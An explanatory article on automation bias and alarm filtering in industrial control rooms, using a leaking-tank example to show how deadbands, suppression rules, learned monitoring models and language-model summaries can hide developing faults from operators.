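# Automation bias and alarm filtering in AI-assisted monitoring of industrial processes

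## What operators see of a plant, and what automation bias is

A refinery, a chemical plant, a gas pipeline or a nuclear power station makes most of its second-by-second adjustments automatically. A few operators in the control room watch screens, answer alarms, change targets when the production plan changes, and take over when the automatic controls are no longer enough. *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, a guide from the consultancy Human Reliability, describes whole plants that one or two operators run from a single room, where they cannot keep every measurement in view. Software therefore determines which measurements reach a screen, which of them sound an alarm and, in the newest systems, what a language model writes about them in plain sentences.

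Operators need software to filter alarms because a serious fault is easy to overlook among two hundred trivial alarms. But filtering can also remove a small deviation that matters, and operators who have learned that the software catches nearly everything have less reason to look for themselves. Psychologists call this reliance automation bias, the tendency to let automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of information. The central question of the subject is how a given design trades the benefit of fewer trivial alarms against the risks of hidden faults and less vigilant operators.

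### A leaking tank

Suppose liquid flows into a tank at 100 cubic metres an hour and leaves through a valve at the bottom. A level controller, a small program that compares the measured level with a target (the setpoint), opens the valve when the level rises and closes it a little when the level falls. Then a weld begins to leak, and over a week the loss grows to 6 cubic metres an hour.

The rate at which a vessel's contents change equals the inflow minus the outflow and the leak. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a simulated chemical plant for testing AI agents, uses the same balance for its reactor. If the controller holds the contents constant, the outflow must fall by the amount of the leak, here from 100 to 94 cubic metres an hour. A valve that passes 2 cubic metres an hour for each per cent of opening therefore closes from 50 to 47 per cent.

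The level, meanwhile, hardly changes. Most such controllers respond both to the present error and to the error accumulated over time, so when a leak grows steadily, they hold the level at a small constant offset from its setpoint. The offset equals the leak's growth rate times the controller's integral time, divided by its gain. If the integral time is half an hour and the gain is 50 cubic metres an hour per metre of level, the offset is about 0.4 millimetres.

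The leak therefore shows in the valve position instead of the level. The valve position has no alarm because valves move all day as throughput or downstream pressure changes, or as the valve wears, and an alarm on every such movement would be a nuisance. The drift from 50 to 47 per cent is a weak signal, meaning a small, slow or ambiguous deviation that indicates a developing fault before any measurement crosses an alarm limit.

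When the cooling water in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant became 3 degrees warmer, the pressure in the distillation column moved by at most 0.011 bar from its normal 1.0 bar, then returned to its setpoint. The cooling-water valve went from about 60 to 69 per cent open. Anyone watching only the pressure would have seen a brief wobble and missed that the column had permanently lost some of its cooling reserve.

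### From the sensor to the screen

Some information is lost at the tank itself. A transmitter turns one physical quantity, such as the pressure at the bottom, into a number, and it usually smooths the signal so that splashing does not register. Anything without an instrument to measure it, such as the wet concrete under the weld, the smell or the hiss, never reaches the control room. A technician walking past might notice the leak on the second day, but highly automated plants send fewer people on rounds.

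The number then enters the distributed control system, the network of computers that runs the controllers, draws the screens and keeps the records. Here the controller cancels the deviation in the level, as it should. The archive may also lose detail, because many archives save space by storing a new value only when it differs enough from the last one. The values they do store reflect control actions. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a guide to process analytics, gives an example from distillation. Returning more liquid to the top of a column (reflux) makes the product purer, but the plant's records showed the opposite relation because the controller and operators added reflux whenever purity fell. Similarly, the leaking tank's records would show almost no relation between leak and level.

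An alarm is a signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition requiring a timely response. Alarm systems usually compare a measurement with a fixed limit. The operator then learns only whether the measurement has passed the limit, not how far away it is, which way it is moving or how fast. Engineers commonly add a deadband, so that the value must retreat some way before the alarm clears, and an on-delay, so that it must stay past the limit for a while before the alarm sounds. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) used both in another simulated plant to stop alarms from chattering on and off. The leaking tank's level never comes near a limit, so it triggers no alarm with or without these settings.

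Alarms that do sound go to the alarm list, where the operator may face too many of them. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than one operator can handle, commonly ten or more in ten minutes. Human Reliability also warns of standing alarms, which remain active after operators acknowledge them, cluttering the list and masking new entries. The remedy is alarm filtering, which is any automatic processing that removes, delays, groups or ranks alarms before the operator sees them. One form is alarm suppression, which prevents the system from announcing an alarm even though its triggering condition holds. Operators can also shelve an alarm, suppressing it temporarily, usually with a time limit.

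Suppose the tank's outflow did have a low-flow alarm, set at 95 cubic metres an hour. It would sound on the sixth day and reveal the leak. But if the plant had cut production slightly that morning, a rule that suppresses low-flow alarms during reduced production could prevent it from sounding. Such a rule is sensible because low-flow alarms are nearly always meaningless at those times, but here it would suppress the only alarm the leak would cause.

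The remaining display is the trend display, which plots measurements against time. Trends belong to the raw data, meaning instrument readings and their history before software turns them into an alarm, a diagnosis or a summary. Over an eight-hour shift, the leak makes the valve close by about 0.14 of a percentage point, which is invisible on a scale from 0 to 100. Over a week, on a scale from 45 to 55, the slope is plain, and subtracting the outflow from the inflow would confirm the leak. But someone has to open that trend, choose that time range and scale, and have a reason to do so on a day with no alarms.

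### When a model writes the summary

A language model adds a step between the instruments and the operator. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes software that collects measurements, calculates selected thermal and hydraulic quantities, and sends them to a model along with a question the operator has typed. The model answers in words. One sample question asks whether it is safe to increase reactor power. A good answer may combine readings that the operator would otherwise have to find across several screens. However, the model does not receive any quantity that nobody chose to calculate, and the process starts with the operator's question, so an operator who does not suspect a leak will not ask about one.

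The view of a plant can also leave out its history. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), the component that proposes a recovery receives a snapshot of the process and a description of the fault, which other software must already have found. The tutorial's example is a stirred tank whose valves normally rest at moderate positions with ample margin. A valve at 47 per cent is also at a moderate position, so only its history reveals the leak.

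Alhazmi shows in more detail how much depends on the summary. A reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, supervised a simulated chemical plant through a text summary of at most 3,800 tokens (fragments of words). The software that writes the summary fits a straight line to the last hour of each measurement. If the measurement has a shutdown limit, the software divides the remaining margin by the slope to get the time left before the limit. If the slope is too small to distinguish from noise, or leads away from the limit, the entry is "stable". The leaking tank would be listed as "stable", which would be true only of its level. During alarm floods, a priority scheme keeps active alarms and safety margins in the text and cuts less urgent material, which is where a weak signal would appear.

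The same text, however, contains a material balance that compares the flows of fresh feed with the flows leaving the plant, and this can reveal a leak even when every level is steady. In tests that varied the summary's contents, Alhazmi found that such derived quantities determined which operating regimes the model could detect and correct. An AI summary can therefore make a weak signal easier to see than any alarm list does, but only if an engineer chose the right quantity to compute beforehand, which the person reading the output cannot easily check.

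Detecting a deviation does not always explain it. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) describes a pattern in which one statistic raises an alarm and another returns to normal. This indicates that the controls have compensated for a disturbance and moved the plant into a condition absent from its history. The disturbance may be a fault or a harmless change in operation, and someone still has to find out which.

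### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea behind the leaking tank appears in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about the process industries. She observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the change, so that no trend is apparent until the situation is beyond control. She proposed that the automatic system itself monitor variables for unusual movements, which for the tank would mean monitoring the valve.

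Her larger argument concerned the person left in charge. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, so an alarm system has to detect rare faults. Bainbridge then asked who would notice when the alarm system was not working properly. Operators are unlikely to notice if they have seen it work acceptably for months. Making them write down the readings does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

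She also described what operators lose when they no longer control a plant by hand. Manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They kept in their heads a set of predictions and decisions about the process, which took time to build. Later researchers use the term situation awareness for an operator's grasp of the plant's present state, what it means and where it is heading. Someone who only monitors has less of it when taking over, which is when they need it most.

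Bainbridge saw reasons to filter alarms. She wrote that operators of a plant with many control loops cannot get quickly to the right place without alarms, preferably with some automatic analysis of them, and that too many flashing red lights confuse people. But she warned that a display ideal for normal running may hide abnormal conditions as they develop. She relied on reasoning and on other people's studies, many of them of pilots, and did not measure this dilemma herself.

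### Automation bias

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, credit the term automation bias to a 1996 paper by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. The term is now used well beyond cockpits and control rooms. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers to enable human overseers to remain aware of this bias.

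The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Taken strictly, this definition fits the case of the tank badly, because an operator who never opens the valve trend has no contradictory information to discount. But the report also includes people who overlook problems that a system fails to flag, so the mismatch is mostly in the wording. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. Labelling data differs greatly from running a refinery, but calling up a week of valve positions also takes extra effort.

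Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when the operator misses a leak because no alarm sounded. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong. A decision aid is software that detects or diagnoses a fault, or recommends an action, and leaves at least the approval to a person. If the aid wrongly attributes the valve's drift to wear, an operator who orders a new valve without comparing the two flows makes a commission error.

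How much opportunity there is for either mistake depends on how much of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided that work into four stages:

- acquiring information, as when software collects the tank's level, flows and valve position;
- analysing it, as when software infers a leak from the difference between the flows;
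- choosing a response, as when software recommends isolating the tank;
- acting, as when software closes the isolating valves.

The degree of automation rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages. Manzey and colleagues give the example of an alarm that names a specific critical situation. Its degree of automation is higher than that of a master alarm, which signals only that something is wrong, and lower than that of a system that also recommends a response. Alarm filtering shapes all the information the operator has to work with, although it can look modest because it belongs to the first two stages.

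Complacency, a related term, means checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants. Infrequent checking alone does not prove complacency, because it may be quite reasonable when the system rarely fails and other work is pressing. Manzey and colleagues distinguish users who see contradictory information and still side with the aid from users who never check, and they treat never checking as much the same thing as complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise explains complacency and automation bias together, through attention.

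Omission errors call for similar caution. Someone who missed the leak might have missed it without the software too, so only a comparison with unaided people can show whether automation caused the error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on her research with Mosier, describes such a comparison. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task, tracking a target while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions on six more. The students knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate.

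The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions. Complete trust in the aid does not explain these errors, because the students underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94. The participants were students in a session of little more than an hour, so the effect may not be the same size for professional operators with years on one plant. Skitka also reports that the aid improved overall performance, with aided students averaging 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the rest.

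## How alarm filtering works and how it developed

Choosing which events to announce is a practice older than computers. Early control rooms had a dial for every measurement, and no operator could watch them all at once, so designers set a limit for each important measurement and fitted a lamp and horn that came on when the value passed it. *Alarms Within Advanced Display Systems* (Danchak, 1982) describes this as a rudimentary form of reporting by exception that quickly grew into an information system in its own right.

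### From wall panels to screens

A hard-wired annunciator panel is an array of small labelled windows with a lamp behind each. Every alarm needed its own switch, cable and window. Each one therefore cost money and took up wall space, which gave engineers a reason to leave out the less useful ones. The windows stayed in the same place for years. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), fixed positions let operators recognise patterns and so cope with a large number of alarms, although the pattern does not show which alarm came first.

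Digital control systems removed most of the cost of adding an alarm. Each alarm became a few settings in a database, and a single level transmitter could have alarms for low, very low, high and very high levels, for a fast change and for a bad signal. According to *No Need for Alarm?*, a guide by the consultancy Risktec, alarms proliferated once they were easy to add. A Solvay chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, which opened in 2015, had about 9,000 alarms. Solvay engineers Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers report that the horn had been disabled since commissioning because there were so many nuisance alarms. Important utility equipment occasionally shut down without anyone noticing.

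Nuclear engineers had met the same problem decades earlier. Danchak wrote that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island illustrated that standard annunciators could not give operators information in the time and form they needed. In his account, each signal at first drove one lamp. Designers later combined signals in wired logic, so that a lamp might light only when two of three sensors agreed. Computers then took over the logic and displayed messages on screens. By 1982, researchers were trying to run models of how faults spread so that the computer could find the disturbance behind the alarms.

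Danchak surveyed five advanced systems. One was HALO, from the Halden Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. It grouped alarm conditions in a hierarchy, which drastically reduced the number on the operator's screen. Another, at the Savannah River nuclear site in the United States, used logic trees to trace pipe leaks and showed only the highest-priority problem. The operator doesn't have to search through dozens of symptoms, but can't see a second, lower-ranked leak. Danchak also knew of no validation of the usual alarm list, in which each new message pushes the older ones down the screen.

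By 2000, nuclear guidance had reached a compromise. In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advanced Alarm Systems*, researchers from Brookhaven National Laboratory concluded that the evidence favoured automatic alarm processing, but that operators needed access to any alarms it suppressed.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, paid for a survey of alarm systems in the chemical and power industries. Bransby and Jenkinson (1997) wrote in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* that the survey aimed to find best practice. In *Alarming performance* (1998), they published results and warned that a poor alarm system can cause operators to miss critical events. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the full survey report concluded that the alarm problems at the Milford Haven refinery, the site of a 1994 explosion, were widespread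 in industry and preventable.

### The standards and their benchmarks

Three documents now define good practice. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first issued Publication 191 in 1999, now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation (ISA) formed a committee on alarms in 1955 and completed a guide to annunciators in 1965, but did not publish ISA-18.2, its standard for managing computer-based alarm systems, until 2009. The current edition is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), and ISA has begun another revision. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted the ISA standard as IEC 62682. The second edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), contains minor technical changes based on the 2016 ISA text.

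The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the benchmarks from the ISA and IEC standards and the third edition of EEMUA 191. The table gives the main benchmarks, with the levels the centre rates as poor.

| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
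| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for about a day or longer) | under 5 (ISA, IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |
| Split of announced alarms by priority | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | – |

The target of one alarm every ten minutes is based on an estimate that an operator needs about that long to assess the situation, act, and see the measurement start to recover. The target comes to 144 alarms a day, but a plant that produced all 144 in one hour would have the same daily average, so the peak rate and the time in flood matter as well. Even the flood target allows about seven hours of flood in a 30-day month. Those hours are likely to fall during upsets. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that this is when a good alarm system is most useful and when most alarm systems fail. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate expects that operators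 will abandon the alarm system if an upset brings more than ten alarms a minute.

### Deadbands, delays and smoothing

The simplest filters act on a single measurement. Suppose a tank has a high-level alarm at 80 per cent, and sloshing pushes the reading above that point forty times in an hour. Without a filter, the operator gets forty alarms. With a deadband of 2 points, the alarm sounds at 80 and clears only when the level falls below 78, so the operator may get just one. But if the level settles at 79, the alarm remains active. If a second fault then raises the level to 84, no new alarm sounds because the first never cleared.

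An on-delay of 30 seconds filters out every excursion shorter than that. If a sticking valve causes a 20-second pressure surge every hour, the surges will never trigger the alarm, although they may be the first sign that the valve is sticking. An off-delay keeps the alarm active for a while after the value returns to normal. If a loose wire interrupts a signal for a moment every 40 seconds, an off-delay of 60 seconds turns the interruptions into one unbroken alarm. This shortens the alarm list, but the operator can no longer tell from it that the fault is intermittent.

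Smoothing the measurement itself delays and shrinks changes in the signal by amounts that engineers can calculate. The usual filter has a time constant τ and delays a steady rise by about τ. It also reduces a pulse of height *H* and length *T* to a peak of *H*(1 − e^(−*T*/τ)). With a time constant of 60 seconds, a 10 bar surge that lasts ten seconds reaches the alarm system with a peak of 1.5 bar.

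All these settings reduce the time the operator has to act. If the plant shuts down at a level of 90 per cent, the level is rising by 1 percentage point a minute, and the operator needs ten minutes to stop the rise, the alarm limit can be no higher than 80 per cent. At that limit, a smoothing delay of 60 seconds and an on-delay of 30 seconds leave only eight and a half minutes. The engineer must lower the limit to restore the ten minutes, but a lower limit produces more false alarms. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate still recommends smoothing, deadbands and delays, with adjustable settings, because a single value fluctuating around its limit can fill the alarm list.

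### Grouping, first-out logic and eclipsing

Other filters combine several alarms. Grouping replaces a dozen alarms on a cooling system with one line, "cooling fault", which is easier to take in and describes the state of the system better than any single alarm. However, if a hot pump bearing has kept "cooling fault" lit since Monday, a leak in the cooling line on Friday will not change the main list unless the software announces the group again for each new alarm. Voting between sensors carries a related risk. If two of three pressure sensors share a blocked connection to the vessel, their wrong readings outvote the correct reading from the third.

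First-out logic filters alarms during a shutdown. When a compressor trips, flows and pressures fall, valves close, and dozens of alarms follow within seconds. The logic displays the alarm that triggered the shutdown and suppresses those that follow from it. This requires a list of expected consequences and an accurate record of what came first. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate asks for time stamps of a tenth of a second or finer for suppression logic. With coarser stamps, two nearly simultaneous events can be recorded in the wrong order, and the operator then starts by investigating the wrong cause.

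A second fault can also look like a consequence of the first. A low-pressure alarm is normal after a compressor trip, but it could also come from a pipe that cracked during the trip. Suppressing every alarm on a list of expected alarms would hide the crack. Engineers can also use the list to reveal faults. Under the Norwegian guidance, the system would suppress alarms from stopped pumps and low pressures after an emergency shutdown, but show a valve that failed to close. The guidance also provides for a "missing alarm", which sounds when an expected alarm does not arrive.

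Eclipsing applies when one measurement has two limits. If a tank's level passes 80 and then 90 per cent, the "high-high" alarm replaces the "high" alarm, since a level above 90 is also above 80. This is harmless when both alarms come from the same transmitter. But many tanks have a separate switch for the upper limit, and then "high-high" without "high" means that one of the instruments is wrong. Eclipsing hides this contradiction because the main list shows only "high-high" whether or not the "high" alarm is active.

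### Priorities, shelving and floods

Ranking removes no alarms but determines which ones operators see first. Priority normally depends on how severe the consequences would be and how soon the operator must act. The leak in the earlier tank example grows slowly, so an alarm on it would probably get a low priority. The operator would deal with it promptly on a quiet afternoon, but in a busy week it could sit at the bottom of the list among meaningless alarms.

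Ranking also stops working when too many alarms share the top rank. In a student dissertation using industrial alarm data, *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, Guy (2016) found that the share of high-priority alarms was five to six times the recommended level. At the Solvay plant, most alarms were "critical" by default.

Shelving lets the operator choose which alarms to suppress temporarily. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate regards it as a last resort for nuisance alarms that the automatic rules have missed. An operator might shelve a tank's high-level alarm for eight hours while a technician repairs the level transmitter. If the repair takes two hours, the tank has no high-level alarm for the next six even though the transmitter works, and an operator who takes over during that time may not know the alarm is shelved. IEC 62682 therefore has clauses on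 records of shelved alarms and on reviewing alarms at shift change.

Flood suppression begins when the alarm rate passes a threshold or a major event, such as the loss of a compressor, triggers a preset rule. The software then removes lower-priority alarms, or a fixed list of expected alarms, from the main display and restores them when the rate has fallen. EEMUA calls one version "automatic alarm load shedding". The method protects the operator's attention during the worst minutes of an upset, but equipment is then under unusual stress and a second fault is more likely than in normal operation.

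The Norwegian remedy is to choose a small set of key alarms, including all those directly related to safety, and always display them in fixed positions. This restores the main advantage of the old panel. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate is much less favorable toward a "silent control room" button, which mutes the alarms during a severe upset, because it allows operating companies to keep a bad alarm system instead of repairing it.

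### When the status flag is wrong

State-based suppression turns alarms on and off according to what the equipment is doing. It is probably the most useful of these techniques, and it depends on a signal that operators seldom look at. Take a pump that normally delivers 40 cubic metres an hour, with a low-flow alarm at 10. Whenever someone stops the pump, the flow drops to zero and the alarm sounds for no good reason. An engineer therefore adds a condition, so that the alarm sounds only if the flow is low and the pump's status flag reads "running". In logic, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

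*alarm = low flow* AND *flag reads running*

| Actual situation | Low flow | Flag reads running | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump runs normally | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Operator has stopped the pump | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump runs, inlet blocked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pump runs normally, flag wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump runs, inlet blocked, flag wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the dangerous case, the pump is running dry and may destroy itself, but the alarm that would have sent someone to look at it and discover the faulty flag is silent. The inputs are identical to those in the second row, where the alarm should be silent, so no rule that uses only these two signals can tell the cases apart.

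In the fourth row, the flag reads stopped while the pump delivers 40 cubic metres an hour, which a stopped pump should not do. A second alarm for this mismatch would expose the bad flag while the pump was still healthy. The mismatch disappears once the inlet blocks, so the operator has to act on it before then.

Another option is to require two signs that the pump has stopped, such as the flag and a motor current of zero. If each wrongly indicates a stop 1 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, both are wrong 0.01 per cent of the time. Independence is doubtful if both signals pass through the same input card.

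Even a correct flag can silence an alarm that operators need. If the motor trips by itself, the flag correctly changes to "stopped" and silences the low-flow alarm just as the plant loses its flow. The rule must therefore check whether anyone ordered the stop, or the plant needs a separate alarm for a pump that stops without an order.

Scofield and colleagues describe the same kind of logic at Solvay, where a low-pressure alarm at a pump's outlet can take account of whether the pump is running. This removes a common nuisance alarm. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate requires that a system not suppress an alarm if the suppression depends on an untrustworthy signal. Smart transmitters and monitoring software can identify many bad signals, such as those from a broken wire. But a contact stuck in the "stopped" position sends a normal signal, so a check of signal quality alone would not catch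 it.

### Justifying alarms and their suppression

Before filtering alarms, it makes sense to review whether each one should exist. In this review, called rationalisation, a team of operators and engineers records each alarm's likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the action the operator should take and the time available. They set its priority from the consequence and the time. An alarm that requires no response is no longer classed as an alarm. At Solvay, alarms also had to indicate something unexpected.

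A team that applied this to the leaking tank's low-flow alarm might delete it as a nuisance. Or they might notice that a leak is one of the causes and replace the alarm with one on the difference between inflow and outflow, which is unaffected by production changes and would sound for the leak days earlier. Both decisions shorten the alarm list equally, and which one the team makes depends on whether someone on it thinks of leaks.

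Weak signals fit awkwardly into such a review because the right response to them is often only to investigate further. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate allows for this by counting purely mental work as a response. EEMUA's guide also covers "alerts", a class of message separate from alarms. A plant could classify its weak signals as alerts, but operators might not read them on a busy day.

Solvay's team reviewed about 9,000 alarms in six months, meeting twice a month for at most five and a half hours. That makes at most 66 hours, or less than half a minute per alarm, so the team must have handled many similar alarms in batches or done much of the work between meetings. Scofield and colleagues report that the alarm load fell by 84 per cent and that 10 to 12 alarms are now active at any time, down from three or four pages of them. The plant turned its horn back on, and operators now quickly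 notice when utility equipment fails. The review also uncovered faulty transmitters and other equipment problems. Scofield and colleagues work for Solvay and had help from the suppliers, but if their account is right, removing alarms made real faults at this plant easier to see.

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's demands for suppression go further. It wants documented criteria for each suppressed alarm and operator training for every condition where suppression acts. Anyone who shelves an alarm or changes its settings may have to enter a name, a reason and an expected duration, and changes to critical alarms need special authorisation. The directorate also rejects "alarm filtering", which it defines more narrowly than usual as software discarding an alarm so completely that no display can show it. A suppressed alarm must leave the main list but stay visible, less prominently, on the detailed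 displays.

IEC 62682 sets requirements for suppression by design and for displaying the suppressed alarms, and it includes a clause on monitoring for unauthorised suppression. EEMUA's guidance has a separate section on authorising and controlling suppression. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends a formal hazard analysis alongside large redesigns.

These requirements let an operator who suspects a problem find the missing alarm. They help less in the pump example, because nothing in the main list would make the operator suspect one.

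### What an alarm count measures

An alarm clean-up at the Petromidia refinery, Romania's largest, cut alarm volume by more than 95 per cent, to within the rates that EEMUA 191 recommends, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania’s largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026). Before the clean-up, operators routinely faced alarm floods, and some alarms stayed active permanently during normal running. The owner, Rompetrol, brought in software from Emerson, which also supplies the control system. Engineers used the software to find the alarms that sounded most often or never cleared, and to check proposed changes to limits, priorities and suppression against records of steady running, start-ups and disturbances.

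At least twenty alarms have thus become one. This is surely a relief for the operators, and experimental evidence supports the idea that it helps them. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton had people look for target alarms in a stream that delivered an item every one, four or eight seconds. The rate affected how well they detected the targets, but the proportion of targets did not. However, those rates are far above any benchmark for a control room, and Stanton concluded that plants should define their alarms better at the outset instead of blocking those that have already triggered.

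But Stanton's participants could find only targets that were in the stream. Similarly, a count of alarms measures the load on the operator but cannot show which faults went unannounced. For example, two plants could each have 20,000 alarms a month, four of which give the first warning of a real fault, and each could cut its total by 95 per cent. One plant repairs a few chattering instruments, which removes 19,000 useless alarms and keeps all four warnings. The other writes suppression rules that remove 19,000 alarms, including the four warnings.

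Engineers would have to measure detection separately, as the share of faults that the system announced in time. They can't count all the faults from the alarm log, because it omits those that triggered no alarm. They would have to collect the faults from maintenance records, inspections and unplanned shutdowns, then run the stored measurements from each through the old and new rules to see which warnings the new rules delayed or removed. The IChemE Safety Centre already suggests a similar replay, in which engineers apply proposed changes to the past month's or year's alarms. But its purpose is to predict the alarm system's performance, which the centre's metrics express mostly as alarm load. A plant with a simulator could use it to test faults that are too rare to appear in the records.

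## How learned monitoring models can hide a real fault

Suppression rules and fixed alarms depend on an engineer anticipating the right case. A learned monitoring model requires less foresight because it learns from past records how measurements usually move together, then scores new readings by how badly they fit that pattern. It can therefore find the relation between a tank's inflow and outflow even if nobody thought of leaks. But what counts as normal depends on those records and the model's settings, and some real faults fit the pattern well enough to go undetected.

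### Two scores for one set of readings

The classic method is principal component analysis (PCA). Engineers take a period of fault-free operation and rescale each of the *m* measurements to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The vector **x** holds the rescaled readings at one moment. PCA finds the directions along which the readings vary most, and the matrix **P** stores the first *k* of these directions as its columns. The scores **t** = **P**ᵀ**x** give the plant's position along each direction, and the diagonal matrix **Λ** holds the variance of each score in the fault-free data. Two statistics follow:

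*T*² = **t**ᵀ**Λ**⁻¹**t**

*SPE* = ‖**x** − **PP**ᵀ**x**‖²

*T*² is large when the plant has moved unusually far in a direction in which it normally varies. **PP**ᵀ**x** is the best approximation of the readings that the *k* directions can give, and the squared prediction error (SPE) measures the remaining difference. SPE is large when measurements no longer follow their usual relationship to one another.

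Suppose production changes make both flows at the leaking tank from the first section vary around 100 cubic metres an hour with a standard deviation of 5, while the difference between them varies by only 1. The direction in which both flows rise and fall together then accounts for 99 per cent of the variance. A production rise of 10 cubic metres an hour gives a *T*² of 4.0 and an SPE of zero. The full leak of 6 cubic metres an hour gives a *T*² of only 0.36, but an SPE of 0.72, 36 times its normal average. If the SPE limit is set so that 1 per cent of fault-free readings exceed it, the alarm sounds after about three days, when the leak has reached 2.6 cubic metres an hour, whereas the low-flow alarm took until the sixth day.

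In a plant simulated by Vyas and Mercangöz, SPE and *T*² responded to a biased pressure sensor at different times. The bias began at 15 minutes and at first raised mainly SPE, because the sensor's reading no longer agreed with the others. The larger rise in *T*² came at about 47 minutes, after the controls had acted on the false reading and changed the plant's actual operating conditions.

An autoencoder is a neural network that does the same job with curves instead of straight lines. One half compresses the readings into fewer numbers and the other half rebuilds them as **x̂**. Training makes the error ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² small on normal data. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) compresses 52 measurements into 32 numbers. The data come from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant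 that has been the standard benchmark since 1993. The paper sets the alarm limit at the 95th percentile of the errors on normal data, so one normal sample in twenty exceeds it. With a sample every three minutes, that makes 24 false alarms a day.

An alarm-flood classifier compares the incoming sequence of alarms with past floods of known cause and names the closest match. A second fault during the flood may appear only as a few alarms that don't fit that match. Predictive models estimate how likely an upset is. *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0* (2024) describes alarms based on the probability that random disturbances will carry the process into an unsafe region, including by routes that hazard reviews had not foreseen. Language models can combine diagnoses, sensor data and maintenance records into written reports, as *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025)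 describes.

### When the fault is already in the records

Suppose the tank had already been losing 3 cubic metres an hour, unnoticed, during half of the training period. The average difference between the flows would then be 1.5 instead of 0, and its standard deviation 1.8 instead of 1. An alarm limit 2.58 standard deviations above the average, equivalent to the 1 per cent limit above, would be 6.1, just above the full leak of 6.

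Engineers often cannot tell how much faulty operation their records contain. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, point out that real pilot plants typically have no labels separating faulty from normal operation. One response is to test detectors on data that include faults, as *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) does with Tennessee Eastman samples of which 4.45 to 21.87 per cent are faulty. Islam and Carden instead trained only on runs chosen for stability. This gives tighter limits but also more false alarms in legitimate conditions missing from those runs.

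Leaving out measurements can also hide a fault. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026), the model received 35 of the benchmark's 52 variables. The researchers had removed the other 17, including two valve settings, because they helped little in distinguishing the known faults. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but a variable that is useless for every known fault may be the only one that reveals an unknown one. The leak in the tank, for example, showed up in a valve position.

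### Faults that resemble permitted variation

A plant that makes several products has several normal conditions, so a single model trained on all of them has to treat a wide range of readings as normal. To test how this affects detection, Islam and Carden trained one autoencoder on three product mixes together and three more on one mix each, then switched the simulated plant to a different mix without signalling the change to the monitor. In the worst case, the pooled model detected 2 of 9 switches, while the single-mix models detected all 9.

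The test is somewhat unfair to the pooled model, which had learned to treat all three mixes as normal. The gap was much smaller on ordinary faults. By the usual measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the pooled model reached 0.68 and the single-product models averaged 0.72. AUC is the chance that a faulty sample scores higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Single-product models also require the correct product setting. If someone enters the wrong product, the result is mostly false alarms, which at least attract attention. Islam and Carden suggest that future software could recognise the product from the readings. This might let some faults go undetected again. If a fault made one product's readings resemble another's, the software could select the wrong model, which would classify the readings as normal.

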